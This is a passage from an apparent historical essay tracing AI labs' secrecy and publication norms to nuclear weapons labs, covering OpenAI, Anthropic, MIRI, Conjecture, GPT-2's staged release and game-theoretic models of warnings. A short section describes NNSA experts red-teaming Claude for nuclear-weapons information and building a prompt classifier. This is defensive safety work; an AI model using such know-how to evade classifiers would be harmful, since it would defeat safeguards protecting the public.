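Nakasone is the best-known case. He retired from the NSA in February 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*, and joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI (2024) said he would first join the committee that advises the board on safety and security, and linked his appointment to protecting its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents, saw a different purpose and wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg,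 2024). He feared the government would read customers' data, which is a separate issue from whether OpenAI's researchers may publish.

Neither OpenAI in its statement nor Snowden in his criticism identified a rule that changed because Nakasone arrived. OpenAI tightened its internal security afterwards, but the Financial Times reported in 2025 that it had sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, which OpenAI believed had copied from its own. OpenAI might have done the same without a former spy chief on its board.

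The policy staff know the classification system well, but they work mostly with governments. Hruby had the closest ties to weapons-laboratory culture because she had run a laboratory. She and Gordon-Hagerty sit on an advisory council and do not manage Anthropic's researchers. The people who run security at the two companies came from technology firms. Stuckey may have brought some experience of government secrecy from Palantir, which sells software to defense and intelligence agencies, but Google's security practice comes from running large computer systems.

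Bench scientists would be best placed to bring the culture Gusterson described to AI companies, but there is no well-documented case of a weapons designer taking a research job at a leading one. James Owen, the chief weapons engineer at Los Alamos, left after more than 28 years, but Tong reported that he went to a nuclear fusion startup. Scientific American quotes Bahrad Sokhansanj, who used to work at Livermore and is now at the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization.

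Some scientists have probably moved from weapons labs to AI companies without attracting notice. Companies announce when they hire generals but seldom when they hire engineers, and people whose best work is secret have a thin public record. The lack of known names is therefore weak evidence that nobody moved, but it does suggest that no senior weapons scientist has had a visible part in running an AI company's research.

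AI companies have recently begun to recruit weapons experts. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an advertisement for a nuclear expert who has worked with a US government laboratory. The expert would test whether models help people build nuclear weapons, ideally with "dual use science proxies", meaning harmless problems that call for similar skills. The tests must be "demonstrably unclassified", which calls for the skill of a laboratory's classification reviewers. Anthropic has created a similar position for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, according to The Jerusalem Post. An advertisement shows only that a company wants such a person. Even if DeepMind fills the post, the physicist would work on dangerous knowledge in a model's answers and would have little say over who may read about a new training method.

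In the other direction, the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit in June 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. A year later the Army added three more, including Serkan Piantino, who had co-founded Facebook's AI research group. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) reports that the first group had advised on munitions supply, industrial investment and drones. The Army created the unit to learn from the companies. Its officers may well become more comfortable with military secrecy, but there is no sign yet that they have brought that attitude back to their employers.

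Military work may also change a company's culture by driving people out. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over the company's current military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner recounts opposing Google's Pentagon deal before he left. If the staff who most dislike government secrecy resign, those who remain may accept it more easily, even without being taught to. Two resignations at one company are too few to show that this has happened.

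### Models inside the fence

Formal cooperation is better documented. Anthropic began first, in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, started to "red team" Claude 3 Sonnet, with experts trying to get harmful answers out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no leading model had been used in a top secret environment before.

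After a year of testing, the two sides built a filter. They had to solve a problem that the born-secret doctrine creates. Anthropic needed to recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, but the government could not tell an uncleared company exactly what made them dangerous. Anthropic describes how they got around this:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a level of classification that Anthropic's team could see.
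2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.
3. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied.
4. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the program and repeated the test.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly, so nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been concerning. In real use almost no prompts are concerning, so even a false alarm rate too low to show up in a few hundred prompts could produce more false alarms than true ones. Anthropic did find false alarms after it began using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing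 the news, and a second step that reads several flagged conversations together cleared them.

The list of warning signs is a good example of a practice inherited from nuclear secrecy, because it works much like a classification guide. It shows outsiders the boundary of a secret subject without revealing the secrets. At Anthropic, the list governs what the company's product may discuss with customers, not what its researchers may tell each other or publish about their own methods.

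OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos to study whether models could help someone make a biological weapon when it agreed, in January 2025, to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that Livermore and Sandia also use. Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) that the company presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the new Trump administration. According to NNSA (2025), the laboratories then moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists use the model for work that includes studying how plutonium ages.

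According to a Vox passage that van der Weij quotes, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and the model weights in locked metal briefcases. The guards were protecting a company's trade secret, though the delivery looked like something from the Cold War.

OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that its researchers with security clearances would advise on the laboratories' nuclear security work. These employees are the clearest case of weapons-laboratory rules in force inside an AI company. They may not share classified information they learn with a colleague who lacks a clearance, even their manager. But the rules protect the government's secrets, and OpenAI remains free to publish or withhold its own research.

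The companies have reasons to accept such terms. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that the weapons laboratories can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects at an unmatched scale, and the results are valuable for training AI. But a supplier can accept a laboratory's terms for one job and run the rest of its business differently. Los Alamos was using IBM's punched-card machines in 1943, and IBM sold similar machines to ordinary businesses.

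Some of the influence runs from the companies to the laboratories. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told an audience at OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026) event that her institution was changing too slowly. She said the laboratory buys smart machines and then "we take all the smart parts out of them that ...", because the machines have to work in classified rooms. She thought the laboratories had good reasons to train people to be deliberate and conservative, but that this culture no longer suited the pace of events.

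### The bomb as a story

AI researchers were reading about the Manhattan Project well before they worked with Los Alamos. In 2023 Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) had become a kind of sacred text for researchers who thought their creations might be catastrophic. Kevin Roose of the New York Times visited Anthropic that summer and met employees who compared themselves to Oppenheimer.

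Readers can draw opposite lessons about secrecy from Rhodes's book. He describes Szilard's campaign to keep fission results out of the journals, but he also gives a central place to Bohr, who thought that only an open world, without secrets between nations, could live safely with the bomb. So the fact that researchers have read the book isn't evidence that they learned secrecy from it.

Sam Altman has often compared AI companies with weapons labs, usually to make a point about something other than secrecy. In a 2019 conversation with the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, he described the Manhattan Project as an effort on the scale of OpenAI, with the level of ambition OpenAI aspired to. In 2023 he and two colleagues suggested that the most powerful AI projects might need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such inspections would require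 AI companies to show outsiders more of their work.

An email exchange from January 2016, which OpenAI published during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, is better evidence. Musk and OpenAI's other founders had received a link to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. It begins with a parable in which well-meaning people, afraid that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, send every household instructions for building one, and the world blows up. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. So people who would decide what OpenAI published were responding to a nuclear story years before they withheld anything important. However, Sutskever did not mention the bomb. He worried that a careless or unscrupulous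 group with enough hardware would build an unsafe system, and he could have reached that view without the parable. He also gave a business reason for staying open in the meantime, which was that it helped with recruiting.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies were leaving their most important methods open to Chinese spies. He credited the decision to withhold Fermi's carbon measurement with sending the German project down the wrong path, a much stronger claim than Weart's "might conceivably". He wanted researchers to work in secure facilities, with clearances, constant monitoring and strict limits on who knew what, as at a weapons laboratory. He also wrote that quantitative trading firms manage to keep their secrets, even though an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. If he is right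 about these firms, AI companies could get much of the protection he wanted without copying Los Alamos.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The recommendation included long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and priority access to supplies, but no request to classify research. President Trump likewise invoked the Manhattan Project's urgency and ambition in his November 2025 order for the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in the national laboratories.

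Nathan Lambert, a researcher known for his work on open language models, is among the critics of the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The comparison fits poorly because the wartime project had one customer, a defined product and a government monopoly on the materials, while several AI companies compete to sell to the public and employ researchers from all over the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues instead that rivals would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, and that a crash program could provoke sabotage. The war helped hide the Manhattan Project, and few outsiders knew there was anything to look for. An AI project of that size would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see.

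The comparison seems to matter less to people who work on nuclear weapons. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) found the scientists at Los Alamos calm about AI. One official responsible for AI there could not remember ever discussing with colleagues whether it might cause a catastrophe.

### The order of events

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It held back the full GPT-2 in 2019. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The NNSA did not start testing Claude until April 2024, Nakasone joined OpenAI's board two months later, and the Los Alamos agreement followed in 2025. These contacts may have reinforced OpenAI's secrecy, but they cannot have started it because they came later.

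Of the three routes, cooperation between institutions has the best evidence. That evidence includes announced agreements, employees with security clearances, and a government list that shapes what Claude will discuss, all of which would be hard to explain without the nuclear secrecy system. This route also has the narrowest scope, since it affects only nuclear topics and classified work. Hiring is well documented for boards and policy teams but barely documented for scientists, and the record does not link any hire to a change in how a company treats its research.

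Stories about weapons labs are the only route by which those labs' norms could clearly have reached OpenAI before it began to withhold results, and the 2016 email is the best single piece of evidence for that route. To learn more, a historian would need to ask the people who drafted the charter and the GPT-4 report what they had in mind, and to read what they wrote to one another at the time.

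## Written policies and actual practice in AI organisations

People who run AI organizations have been writing down their reasons for secrecy since about 2016. These documents are the most direct evidence of where the rules came from, because the writers often named the danger they feared or the field they were copying. They are weaker evidence of what the organizations do, since an organization can publish one reason and act on another.

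### The reasons OpenAI gave

In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that OpenAI could become less open. He was answering a competitor's complaint, according to the thread that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints from the court record of Musk's lawsuit. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the essay with the parable about homemade atomic bombs. The essay mainly argues that openness is dangerous in a race between developers. A careful developer wants time to test a powerful system, but if it publishes everything, a careless one can download the work and go ahead at once, so the least cautious person determines how fast development goes.

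When OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to rebut Musk's lawsuit, the body of its post quoted Sutskever up to the words "not share the science" and left out the end of his sentence, which was about recruiting. The missing words show that OpenAI's early openness was partly a hiring policy, which the company could drop once it no longer needed openness to recruit.

OpenAI wrote in its Charter of April 2018 that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter gave no criteria for withholding a result and did not name who would decide. It also gave no commercial reason for publishing less. When OpenAI left the model's size and training method out of its GPT-4 report in 2023, it cited the competitive landscape before safety. Competition may have become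 a reason only after 2018, but by OpenAI's own later account, its founders had concluded in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money.

### GPT-2 and the language of computer security

Two months before the Charter, researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere published a long report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. They recommended adopting good practices from fields with more experience of research that can do harm as well as good, and their main example was computer security. They asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding, as security researchers wait to publish a software flaw until the developer has had a chance to fix it.

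They also suggested letting customers use a model through a central service without seeing its technical details. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now sell their strongest models this way, which limits misuse and also protects their trade secrets. The group had already observed that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property, and had warned against citing misuse as an excuse to protect a company's competitive position.

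OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first prominent test of staged release, in which a developer publishes weaker versions of a model first and watches what people do with them. In February, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and a small version of the model, but held back the larger ones. It released bigger versions in May and August while several universities studied possible misuse, and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This differed from classification because publication was the expected outcome, and because OpenAI had described its method from the start, so outsiders could try to rebuild the model.

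OpenAI called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace that phrase to computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. They found that OpenAI's critics had borrowed from the same field:

- A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code. Its members argued that malicious people would build such a model anyway, that studying an attack helps defenders, and that relying on obscurity is poor security.
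- Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in information security.
- Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who rebuilt GPT-2, complained that OpenAI was waiting several months when security researchers often wait about one.

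Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the analogy between computer security and AI research. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone is harder to change. They also thought that each profession's disclosure norms rest on unstated assumptions about whether a defense exists. For example, in 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher who had earlier found a flaw in the Clipper Chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

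The strongest evidence against a weapons-laboratory origin for AI publication norms is that both sides of the best-known dispute argued in the terms of a civilian field that generally favors disclosure. But Shevlane and Dafoe were studying a public debate, mostly in 2019, about text generators. Their evidence explains how researchers came to talk about misuse, and does little to explain why companies hide their training data or the size of their models.

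### The bird flu papers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, also praised biology's debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat. The best-known episode began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

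In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments.

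No one found a workable way to share the details. In February 2012 most of the experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing the papers in full. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and in March the board endorsed Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within three months, although Fouchier first had to get an export license from the Dutch government.

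Like Gregory Breit's committee in 1940, the board relied on journals to cooperate and tried to send sensitive results only to people who needed them. But the flu results were harder to contain, because the papers came from two countries and Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. American policy since 1985 had also made classification the government's tool for restricting federally funded basic research. Officials therefore had no ready procedure for anything between classifying such work and leaving it open.

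AI researchers who looked to biology for a way to withhold part of a paper found an attempt that had failed, but biology had better-established ways of reviewing risk before an experiment begins. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that specialist bodies classify microorganisms by danger and that ethics boards review proposals for research on people. They suggested that AI researchers might assess risks at the start of a project, when stopping or redirecting it would restrict publication less.

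The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, gave similar advice in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, managers to consider them earlier in a project, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky submissions. Most of this advice asked researchers to disclose more, and none of it was binding.

### MIRI's closed door

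The organizations whose written policies went furthest toward secrecy were small and worried about something other than fraud or fake news. In November 2018, Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI, a California nonprofit, studied how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend.

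Under the rule, a result would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares did not define levels of secrecy or name anyone to make the decision. He mentioned the public, other closed research groups and highly security-conscious groups as possible recipients, and warned that delays could be very long.

His main worry was that nobody could predict what a basic insight would lead to. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the largest possible error in a calculation, makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster, so he thought a similar discovery about AI would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them might help others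 build the powerful systems MIRI feared.

Soares also thought that the prospect of publication held his researchers back. They shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. These reports came from people who shared the worry, and there was no comparison group. He also expected secrecy to help concentration somewhat, citing early scientists who had worked alone or in remote places and startup founders who had found "stealth mode" useful.

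The arrangement is closer to Oppenheimer's colloquium at Los Alamos than to need-to-know rules. Soares gives no sign of having copied Los Alamos, and a group that fears outsiders but needs internal criticism could easily develop the same arrangement independently.

He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers and to show donors that its work deserved support, and it would get less criticism from scientists elsewhere. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step useful "if only so that it generates data" on the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The step generated very little data. In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research had largely failed, and outsiders who had not seen it could not judge whether secrecy had helped or harmed it.

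### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published much more detailed rules in 2022. An information hazard, or "infohazard", is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, such as code or a theory that leads to faster training of neural networks. Even the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in, a published technique for faster training counts, because the news would draw attention to the technique. The rules for the Smyth Report had also taken into account what rivals could infer from the bomb's success.

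The policy sorts repositories of code, projects and, where necessary, single ideas into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to release it to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list, possibly including outsiders | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory | Every project member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
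| Public | Anyone | Nothing further, and Conjecture assumes it cannot take the information back |

The infohazard coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who had access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader chose each project's secrecy level when it began. Any employee could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Work that could conceivably make AI more capable was to start as secret. To add someone to a secret project, a member consulted the leader and gave the others a chance to object, and Leahy made the final decision. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect.

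Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. The calculation assumes that everyone knows every secret and that people keep or leak secrets independently of one another. Real leaks may cluster, for instance when morale is poor, but the argument for telling fewer people still holds.

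Conjecture's policy calls "need to know" its "default mantra", and ideally employees would not know even how many secret projects existed. This is closer to weapons laboratory practice than MIRI's rule or OpenAI's Charter is. Unlike a weapons laboratory, however, Conjecture had no guide listing secret topics. Releasing a secret required the consent of everyone who knew it, so widely shared secrets were harder to release, whereas a classification officer does not need that consent. Conjecture also preferred people to share secrets by word of mouth, so historians may find few records beyond the access lists.

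Conjecture did not credit a source for its rules. There is direct evidence of contact with MIRI, since its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, commented on the rules and Conjecture considered asking him to be one of its trusted outsiders. "Need to know" is a military phrase, but Conjecture could have picked it up from computer security. When the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, they gave the military need-to-know rule as an example. Computer security's rules about who may see what therefore come partly from military practice. The custom of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public came instead from disputes between independent researchers and software companies.

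Conjecture's rules also had a different purpose. The company wrote that it wanted to prevent leaks, particularly accidental ones, and was not yet trying to stop spies. Outsiders cannot tell how well the rules worked, because the number of projects they covered was also meant to be secret.

### Transparency scores

The largest AI companies have published less about their internal rules than Conjecture did, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by what they release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

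Some of this change comes from how the researchers measured. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which included information the companies had not published before. In 2025 they changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The scores therefore do not prove that the same companies became much more open and then much more secretive.

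Differences within one year are easier to interpret. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Commercial strategy explains that gap better than danger does, since IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. Danger cannot explain much of it, because Midjourney's image generators pose less of a security risk than the strongest language models, and most of the questions do not ask for anything a criminal could use.

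Companies disclose least about their training data, and fear of lawsuits is another motive for this secrecy. Authors, artists and news organizations have sued AI companies for copying their work, and a company that lists its sources may be supplying evidence against itself. This motive is separate from concerns about national security or misuse, and is not quite the same as protecting an advantage over rivals.

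### Publication review and project lists

In a 2019 statement that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, Google said that it generally sought to share its research but first reviewed "the potential risks for abuse". The factors it listed were the scale of benefit and harm, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the risk.

A Financial Times report of April 2025 described a commercial purpose for Google DeepMind's limits on publishing research. Current and former employees told the newspaper that the company's six-month embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee also said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked such papers and said it published them under a "responsible disclosure policy".

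If both descriptions are right, Google follows computer security norms when it reviews papers on flaws in other companies' products, but judges papers on its own best methods by their commercial value. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but their account fits Google's incentives. Hassabis, who had warned Musk in 2016 about the dangers of sharing AI, was running the laboratory when it tightened these rules.

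The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI managers had restricted some projects to listed employees, a practice called "tenting". Staff working on Strawberry, the code name for the model later released as o1, had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

The tents around OpenAI's o1 project were compartmentalization in all but name. The project was finished before the alarm over DeepSeek in early 2025, so the practice did not begin in response to it. The practice need not have come from weapons laboratories either, since Apple has long required employees to check that a colleague has been told about an unreleased product before discussing it. Tents protect algorithmic secrets from both rivals and foreign spies, so their use alone does not show which OpenAI feared more. They also reduce the number of colleagues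 who can find a mistake, a problem that scientists complained about in the Manhattan Project.

### Mythos Preview and its partners

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a limited group of partners instead of the public. The partners could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. This follows the logic of computer security more closely than the staged release of GPT-2 did, because many of the organizations that got early access could fix the flaws it found. OpenAI had no equivalent group to warn about GPT-2, since no organization could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news.

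Preventing misuse is therefore a convincing motive for limiting access. Anthropic also bound its partners to confidentiality terms, and the motive for those depends on what they cover. Secrecy about an unrepaired flaw protects everyone who uses the software, but secrecy about how often the model failed, or how much human help it needed, would mainly protect Anthropic. The company's belief that the model was dangerous was also good publicity, and partners were among the few outsiders who could say whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic believed.

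### The evidence METR could not print

In November 2026 METR, the outside evaluator that had criticized Anthropic's sabotage report, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers' work.

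That reason is equally consistent with fearing a race and wanting to win one, since in either case a company would not want rivals to learn how to go faster. Anthropic has often warned about racing, but the redactions would look the same either way. A stricter test would be whether the company also withholds such evidence when publishing it would help its business.

Readers have to accept METR's estimate largely on trust, because they cannot check the calculation or look for another explanation of the speed-up. They are still better off than if Anthropic had published its own figure, because METR saw the evidence and told the public how much of it was missing. Los Alamos scientists could also review one another's secret papers, but outsiders did not usually learn that a particular finding rested on evidence they could not see.

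### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

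According to OpenAI, the motive was routine protection of confidential information, and an employee who is allowed to talk to an evaluator may still break a rule about what to send or how. The researchers say the company was protecting itself from criticism. The public cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information was shared, which OpenAI treats as sensitive.

Government secrecy rules ban retaliation against whistleblowers, though James Doyle's case at Los Alamos showed how little protection that ban can give. The executive order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment. AI companies face no comparable ban on keeping embarrassing facts secret, and their employees depend on whatever whistleblower laws and internal channels apply. Even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, its other employees may now say less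 to outside evaluators because they cannot be sure what they are allowed to share.

### A ladder for disclosure

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a way to make such decisions easier to check. His *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* starts from evidence that safety research already gets little outside checking. In a pilot, he coded ten papers and found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as about 28 percent, and Navaie did all the coding himself.

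He proposes four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
| Public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with the reason on record |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the result |
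| Delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, the material later |

A committee would approve each restriction. It would normally include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study and an outside expert. The committee would have to describe who could misuse the material, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, consider ways to reduce it, choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for review. A public log would list the members' names and the kind of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new.

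The committee would take over a decision that belonged mainly to the chief executive at Conjecture, and that MIRI and OpenAI's Charter assigned to nobody in particular. The review date would also prevent secrecy from continuing by default, which happened with the patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The log comes closest to supplying what was missing in the 2025 and 2026 cases. If Google DeepMind had to record why it delayed a paper, or Anthropic why it redacted a page, outsiders could compare the reasons over time.

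Navaie intends the ladder to cover trade secrets as well as dangerous information, but the plan does not work well for trade secrets, which companies guard most closely. His committee must explain who could misuse the material, and a missing answer counts against the restriction. A company that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals could not answer honestly. It would have to publish, ignore the procedure or describe its competitors as a threat, and that last explanation would be hard to distinguish from the reason Anthropic gave METR.

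## Theory of when withholding a result reduces harm

A committee of the kind Keivan Navaie proposes would have to judge whether withholding a particular result reduces harm. The answer depends on things the committee can only estimate, such as how soon someone else will find the result and whether anyone can build a defense first. Philosophers and social scientists have used definitions, simple probability and game theory to work out how to combine these estimates.

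### What a refusal to publish reveals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorted information hazards into types, counting the risk from true information that might spread as well as from information that already has. Four of the types matter for research results:

- **Data hazard:** specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb.
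- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough. A capable team may need only the thought that fission could drive a bomb.
- **Attention hazard:** someone draws attention to information that is already public. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, and a warning about one of them shortens the search.
- **Signaling hazard:** a message reveals something about its sender. A company that warns of a dangerous capability also reveals that it has built a model with that capability.

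Removing the details from a paper deals only with the data hazard. If the journals had cut the methods from the bird flu papers, readers would still have learned that two laboratories had made the virus able to spread between mammals.

Secrecy can attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and work harder on it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, rivals learn more about where to look from a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a subject than from one that has never published on it.

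A vague public warning about a security flaw now seems to help attackers more than it used to, because AI can find the flaw from a hint. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that his website was receiving probes for a flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix for discussion (quoted in Willison 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). The attackers may have read the fix itself, which reveals more than a hint. But Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could find the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about, according to Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. His experience covers only one software community.

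*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the signaling hazard as a game between two AI laboratories. Laboratory A has proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders act. But Laboratory B knows that such findings are more common in advanced projects, so it may conclude that A is ahead and speed up its own research. A loses more from this if it is ahead, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. B knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of A's progress.

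Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and that B gains from speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced is at least 50 percent. An advanced laboratory loses 2 units if it is chased, and a less advanced one loses 1. A laboratory gains 2 units from issuing a warning, but preparing it takes effort equivalent to anywhere from 0 to 10 units, with every amount equally likely. In Ding's equilibrium, B speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories report 10 percent of their findings and the others 15 percent, so exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories.

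If a government subsidy raises the value of a warning to 3 units, the reporting rates rise to 15 and 22.5 percent, and B speeds up after three quarters of warnings. Half the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so a regulator who studied only the published warnings could miss that the race had sped up.

Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both sides, voluntary warnings lower that risk overall, even when they provoke a chase. This is because a laboratory that expected the chase to do more harm than the warning prevented would have kept quiet. With subsidies, this result may not hold. The model also leaves out direct evidence of progress, which real warnings often include. For example, Anthropic published performance results along with its warning about Mythos Preview.

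### When several groups hold the same result

Suppose ten well-meaning groups independently discover the same dangerous result, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one publishes.

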